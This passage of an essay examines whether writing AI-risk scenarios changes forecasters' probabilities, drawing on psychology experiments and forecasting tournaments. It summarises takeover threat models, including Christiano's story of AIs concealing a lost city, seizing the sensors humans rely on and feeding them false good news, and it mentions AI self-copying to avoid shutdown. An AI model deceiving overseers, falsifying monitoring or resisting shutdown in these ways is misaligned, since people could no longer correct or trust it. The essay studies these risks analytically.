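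Karnofsky later reported a change of mind. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that society's response to AI had disappointed him but that he had more hope than a few years before. Governments had seemed to be taking the danger seriously in 2023, but since then even moderate attempts at regulation had failed. His reasons for hope were technical. Researchers had already had two and a half years to study AIs that were capable enough to be informative but too weak to take over, whereas some writers had expected AI to go quickly from the level of a not very bright person to far beyond Einstein.

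He had also expected companies to give AIs long, open-ended jobs, such as making money by any means, and to reward them only for the result, which would teach them to seek power. But companies had got further than he expected by training AIs on short tasks with easily checked results. He had described open-ended training as obvious in his earlier writing, so several years of writing about the future hadn't led him to question that assumption.

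80,000 Hours summarised his odds of things going well despite continued recklessness as roughly even. His earlier "more than 10%" was a minimum, and avoiding an AI takeover is only part of things going well, so the two figures don't show a rise from 10% to 50%. He had clearly become more optimistic, but he attributed the change to the way AI had developed and not to his stories. By then he had also joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, and acknowledged that he had a large financial stake in the company.

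### What Critch thought the failure stories left out

Critch and Christiano, both AI safety researchers, posted failure stories within two weeks of each other in spring 2021. Critch thought that people worried about AI focused too much on aligning an AI with its operator. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he argued that interactions among many firms and AI systems could cause human extinction without any single one being responsible.

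A robust agent-agnostic process keeps going no matter who carries out each step. Critch's everyday example was a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that person alone.

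His main story, "The Production Web", begins with software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it decide faster, so their competitors have to use it too. Automated companies start trading mainly with one another, and people can no longer follow what they are doing. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators can't point to any harm. By the time people understand that the companies aren't serving them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

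Critch then changed the details, so that in a second version AI replaces engineers before managers, and in a third the banks automate themselves instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition pushes every company towards automation, whichever job goes first. Changing the details this way helps separate a mechanism from the plot around it, and few scenario authors have tried it. However, Critch already believed in the mechanism. He had argued for studying interactions among many AIs in an earlier post, and he described the new post as adding the concrete extinction stories that the earlier one lacked.

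Christiano had drafted his own story some months before Critch's post, which reminded him to publish it. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AIs run factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. When a financial adviser puts its clients' money into a fraud, developers train later advisers to avoid frauds that will come to light. When drones in a war game hide the loss of a city, the army checks with satellites. Each fix works, but people come to rely on sensors that AIs have built and maintain. In the end the AIs seize the sensors and make them show good news forever, while the humans are dead or powerless.

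In Christiano's story, alignment is harder than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, and he didn't present it as his forecast. He called it the latest in a long series of gradually improving stories. He thought it "very plausible" that working through such stories would change his views about alignment, but he didn't report that it had.

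### What Christiano and Critch conceded

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano questioned the plot one decision at a time. He asked why the shareholders end up with nothing if each company's AI is aligned with them. He argued that an aligned company would automate, trade and invest just as quickly, then hand over the proceeds, and that an aligned AI chief executive would warn the board where things were heading.

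Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to stop operating this way, but they would fail to agree. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment, so he saw Critch's scenario as a familiar problem.

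They also disagreed about how much a company loses by caring about people. Christiano estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and you saved 95%, your share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, you would keep nearly 70% of your share.) Critch agreed that looking after humans would cost very little in the long run, but he thought that companies indifferent to them could gain a decisive lead early on.

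Another commenter gave an example that fits Critch's mechanism better. In it, two governments hand military decisions to AIs that sincerely try to help but are worse at bargaining than anyone realises. Each AI commits itself to retaliate at once if provoked, and persuades its government that this is safe. A war starts and moves too fast for people to step in. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough to be in charge of weapons should also be able to predict the disaster. The commenter still thought leaders might overestimate their AIs, especially under pressure to keep up with a rival.

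Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies in his story, and said he should have made it clearer that they had failed to bargain. He also agreed with a reader that Christiano's story would stop being plausible if people greatly reduced either the alignment failure or the failure to coordinate. Christiano granted that alignment comes in degrees and that AI creates serious risks besides misalignment. He agreed that companies bent on production would have an advantage once everyone was copying them, but still didn't see how they would get ahead in the first place. He continued to think that solving alignment would prevent the disaster in "The Production Web".

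So the stories helped them find out where they disagreed, but neither reported a new probability as a result. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, did say that conversations with Critch had convinced him that it isn't very important to settle whether the next researcher should work on alignment or coordination.

In the same discussion, Critch gave a chance of 10% or more that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their AIs until humanity died out this century, and a chance of no more than about 3% that a single AI power would take over. He said both figures had fallen significantly over the previous three years or so, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressuring the technology industry.

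## What a workshop and controlled experiments show

Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Critch could each report only on themselves. Finding out how writing a scenario affects people in general would require giving many people the same exercise and recording their forecasts before and after. Lifland and Charlie Griffin ran a workshop in 2024 that came close to this. Psychologists have run similar experiments with control groups, but their subjects were mostly students who spent a few minutes thinking about elections, illnesses or ball games.

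### The 2024 workshop

The participants first wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then met in groups of three to review, discuss and revise their scenarios. To guide the discussions, according to *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024), the organisers' account, each reader imagined having watched another person's scenario come true up to a certain stage and said what their own median forecast for superintelligence would be at that point. Similar questions covered the chance that people would lose power and the chance of a good future.

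Questions like these help locate a disagreement. Suppose Ann's median is 2030 and Ben's is 2045, and AIs automate coding in the third stage of Ann's story. If seeing that stage happen would move Ben's median to 2031, he and Ann disagree mainly about how soon AIs will automate coding. If it would move his median only to 2043, they disagree about the takeoff.

The answers can also reveal that a forecaster's own numbers don't fit together. Say Ben gives a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2035 and a 20% chance that Ann's story comes true as far as stage three. If it does, he would raise his 30% to 70%. His chance if it doesn't, x, then has to satisfy

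0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × x = 0.3,

so x is 20%. But Ben may feel that he would still say 30% without stage three. In that case the total comes to 38%, and he has to change at least one of his numbers. He would have changed his mind without any news from the outside world, though he would owe the change to reading Ann's story and not to writing his own.

Nobody knows whether the workshop changed anyone's forecasts, because the organisers' account gives none from before and after it. Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly because it got people to do something they had already wanted to do. So the participants already liked the idea of scenarios, and they could have enjoyed the writing without changing any beliefs. Lifland's own median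 for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of that year, but he has never linked this to the workshop.

Six participants shared their scenarios publicly, including "Ajeya", presumably Cotra. One reader checked a figure in her rough notes by calculating how much computing 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do in a month at half their top speed. The answer, about 6.5 × 10^25 calculations, was close to Epoch AI's estimate for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Detailed scenarios encourage this kind of checking, but nobody reported changing a forecast because of it.

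The organisers also published their instructions and, later, a template for a simplified version, which they ran at The Curve conference in late 2024. Anyone who repeats the workshop could easily ask participants for their median forecast at the start and again after the writing.

Romeo Dean and another organiser ran a modified version of the workshop for AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and talking in small groups. The organisers dropped the questions about what people would believe after seeing part of someone else's scenario, and thought the workshop was better without them. Those questions had come closest to measuring how a story changes a forecast. The organisers also added forecasts of seven benchmarks, which the students entered as private questions on Metaculus, and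 later decided that about three would have been enough. Someone could score these forecasts against the results of January 2025.

### Imagining one outcome

Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reported two experiments that made the comparison missing from the workshop. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it was more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

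In the other experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match. But the two groups didn't differ in their predictions of the team's season record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference.

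The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. It would be a mistake to apply this directly to the *AI 2027* authors, who made dozens of numerical estimates as well as picturing the outcome. Carroll's football result is weak evidence that imagining an outcome affects some judgments about it but not others. Writing a scenario might therefore change an author's general sense that AGI is close without changing, for example, their estimate of how quickly time horizons double. This is a guess based on a single experiment, but worth testing.

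Other studies found that imagining an event affected what people expected in their own lives and what they did. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) described earlier work in which people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to think it more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

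Sherman and colleagues then tested events that are hard to imagine. They told students about an illness and asked some of them to imagine having it. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that are harder to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than did students who had only read about it. Imagining the harder symptoms had the opposite effect.

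This second result is relevant to plot holes. The *AI 2027* team couldn't write a realistic good ending that allowed years for alignment, and that difficulty alone could have made such an ending seem less likely to them, whatever the actual odds. The students had no reason to think an inflamed liver was rarer because it was hard to picture, while the *AI 2027* team could say which part of the geopolitics didn't work. An author who can give a reason like that has better evidence than the students had, but may still give it too much weight.

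Imagining something doesn't always make it seem more likely. *A Terrible Future* (2019) reported that people who imagined a terrorist attack abroad didn't see terrorism as any riskier than a control group did. Their sense of the risk was also unrelated to how realistic they found the imagined attack. This may be because most people already have a vivid picture of a terrorist attack from the news, so imagining another adds little. The same may be true of people who have worked on AI risk for years. By January 2024 Kokotajlo had long been writing about AI takeovers, so one more scenario was unlikely to make the idea much more familiar to him.

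### Explaining a second outcome

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports the experiments most useful to scenario writers, because it also identifies a remedy. In the first experiment, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The information showed no connection between taking risks and doing the job well. Students who then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated a correlation of 0.65 on average, while those who explained the opposite estimated −0.17. A control group that did maths problems instead estimated 0.32.

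Other students explained one of these relationships and then a different one, which was either the opposite of the first or no relationship at all. Either way, their average estimates all fell between 0.26 and 0.33, about the same as the control group's.

The third experiment is closer to forecasting, because it used a real event and people who cared about it. In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman paid 115 baseball fans $5 each to read about the seven teams in one division of the National League. Most of the fans then explained how the Montreal Expos might have finished first, and some went on to explain a win by another team. Afterwards everyone estimated the Expos' chances:

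| What the fans explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

One written explanation added 23 percentage points, and a second removed most or all of that effect unless it was about the Florida Marlins. The Marlins were a new team, and new teams nearly always do badly in their first season, so their success was hard to believe. Hirt and Markman concluded that a believable alternative makes people realise that the result is less predictable than they thought, so they start considering other possibilities. When people fail to explain an unbelievable alternative, they stay with the outcome they started with.

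Even the fans who explained nothing were probably too confident in the Expos. On average they expected the Philadelphia Phillies to finish slightly higher. If the Phillies were at least as likely to win as the Expos, the two teams together would have had at least a 92% chance, leaving no more than 8% for the other five. (The Phillies did win.)

An author who writes a single story about AGI in 2027 is in much the same position as the fans who explained only an Expos win. A second story in which AI progress stalls should help, but only if the author can make the stall believable. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they split in late 2027, after AIs have automated AI research, so the second ending is an alternative to the AI takeover but not to the early date.

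A second story may remove some of the bias even if it ends much like the first. In Hirt and Markman's other experiment, 548 students read about two invented high school football teams. Some explained a narrow win for one team and then an easy win for the same team. The facts they remembered still favoured that team more than those the control group remembered, but their predictions were no more biased than the control group's.

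Subjects who knew more about baseball were less affected. Among the fans who explained only an Expos win, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz gave the Expos lower chances (a correlation of −0.41). Knowledge should protect AI forecasters too, but probably less, because they can't learn from past arrivals of AGI the way fans can learn from past seasons.

The difference in time is harder to allow for. These explanations took minutes. Hirt and Markman cite a study in which the effect of explaining a theory lasted a week, but months of drafting could make the effect stronger or weaker. An author who spends a year on a story becomes very familiar with it but also has time to think of objections, and reviewers supply more. Kokotajlo's case counts against a strong effect, because his median moved one year further into the future while his team was writing about 2027. Based on the experiments,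 we would have expected it to stay the same or move towards the story's date.

### Ten likely steps

Explaining an outcome can make it seem too likely, and adding details to the explanation can do the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy: people judge that two things will both happen with a higher probability than they would give to one of them alone. This can't be right, because

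P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the last term is never more than 1.

Their subjects included 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

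*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, warns that futurists' predictions become more convincing and less probable with every detail they add. But each forecaster in the experiment saw only one version of the question, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic crisis that the others hadn't considered. If so, the error was in failing to think of that route, and the scenario helped those who read it. Similarly, a scenario author who discovers a new route to AGI can justifiably raise their estimate of the chance of AGI, but should not give the full story a higher chance than AGI by all routes combined.

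A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Each step would need about a 93% chance for the full story to have an even chance. Small mistakes about single steps compound. If imagining each step leads an author to say 85% instead of 80%, the author's estimate for the full story rises from 11% to 20%, and at 90% per step it rises to 35%.

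This is weak evidence about the author's timeline, because the same milestone can be reached in other ways. If AGI has an 11% chance of arriving by 2027 as the story describes and a 20% chance of arriving by then some other way, the total is 31%. Adding an eleventh step with an 80% chance, such as a leaked memo, cuts the story's share to about 9% but leaves the total at 31%, as long as AGI doesn't depend on the leak. *AI 2027* takes this into account by giving its forecasts separately from the story. Readers who take the story as the forecast are at more risk of the fallacy than the people who wrote it.

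Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make a plan's success look more probable than its failure, because success needs a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. If a treaty depends on ten safeguards and each has a 95% chance of holding given that the others do, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. *AI 2040* seems to avoid this error, since it gives its own plan no more than a 20% chance of happening.

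### Tetlock's experts and the sum of their probabilities

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts, tested scenarios on people much more like the AI forecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described exercises in which specialists worked through several possible futures for a country they studied. Each future seemed more likely to them once they had thought through how it could happen, so the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

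Here is an invented example with three outcomes, of which exactly one must happen:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After it | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country stays as it is | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| It reforms | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| It breaks up | 15% | 30% | 22% |
| Total | 100% | 135% | 100% |

The expert now gives every outcome a higher chance than before, so the chances add up to more than 100%. After they are rescaled to total 100%, the favourite has a lower chance than it did originally and the other two have higher ones. Whether this improves the forecast depends on whether the original 60% was too high.

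The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, were more prone to this inflation than the hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. In most other respects the foxes did better. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book, that when a result surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their earlier statements required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Some hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Willingness to take new possibilities seriously therefore seems to help people learn from events, but to hurt them when the possibilities are imaginary.

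Tetlock's specialists were forecasting in their own field, as scenario authors do, so this is better evidence than the experiments on students. But they considered several futures at once, so their mistake showed up when their probabilities were added together. Someone who writes one detailed story and then gives one probability has no total to check. If writing *AI 2027* had raised Lifland's probability of an early AGI by five percentage points, his published medians would not have revealed it.

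### Writing several scenarios

People who use scenarios professionally usually write several, partly to avoid becoming attached to one. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, recommends covering a range, such as a best, a middle and a worst case. Each may be improbable, but the aim is to identify the extremes and prepare for them. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* similarly argues that AI policy researchers should compare how strategies would perform in different futures, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions.

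This is a sensible use of scenarios, but it isn't evidence that they make anyone's probabilities more accurate. Some evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament involving Tetlock. The organisers gave some forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes the training as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment. The scenario version taught them to question their assumptions, look for the forces driving events and consider best and worst cases. It also taught them to make their probabilities add up to 100%, the check that Tetlock's experts had needed. However, these forecasters were answering short questions about world affairs after brief training, which is very different from spending a year drafting a scenario.

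*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of the research organisation RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus, proposes combining scenario planning with forecasts from a crowd. This would have suited the 2024 workshop, where people who hadn't written a scenario could have forecast its steps and the author could have compared their forecasts with his own.

Hirt and Markman's experiments remain the best support for writing more than one story, and they also cast doubt on the workshop's feedback. In the firefighter experiment, students who had explained only one relationship were as confident in their judgments as the others, so they apparently didn't notice the bias. Each workshop participant wrote one story and then discussed two others. The discussion may have improved the accuracy of their forecasts more than the writing did, even though they found it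 less valuable. Settling this would require forecasts from before and after each session.

### Four months of argument and eight weeks more

Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, measured how much people change their forecasts when they exchange arguments about AI at length. Neither asked people to write scenarios, but both give a rough idea of how much this kind of effort might change a forecast.

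The first was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In four stages, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

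Neither group had an obvious reason to defer to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

For the second project, in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were experts who were worried about it. They spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking online and on video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

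| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their forecasts changed so little. Many participants didn't credit the arguments for the changes they did make.

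The baseball fans moved much further after writing one explanation. Odds are a fairer comparison than percentage points, because a forecast of 0.10% has little room to fall. Explaining an Expos win multiplied the forecast odds of a win by about 2.6, from 0.85 to 2.19. The sceptics' odds of a catastrophe rose by a factor of about 1.2, and the worried experts' odds fell by a factor of about 1.3. The fans probably had no firm opinion about the Expos' exact chances, whereas people who have argued about AI for years have already heard most of the arguments. In this respect, scenario authors are more like the people in the collaboration than like the fans.

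The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and a scenario has many steps. They said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system. One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

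The project doesn't show how much a scenario would change the forecast of someone who hasn't settled on a view, or of someone who writes the argument instead of hearing it. It also concerned the chance of a catastrophe, and forecasts of that may be harder to change than forecasts of a date. The two groups already agreed that AI better than humans in nearly all economically important fields would probably arrive by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried experts. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried experts' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

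Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. Similarly, Lifland's only explanation for the first three years of the shift in his forecast while drafting *AI 2027* was that he had been spending time with people whose timelines were shorter.
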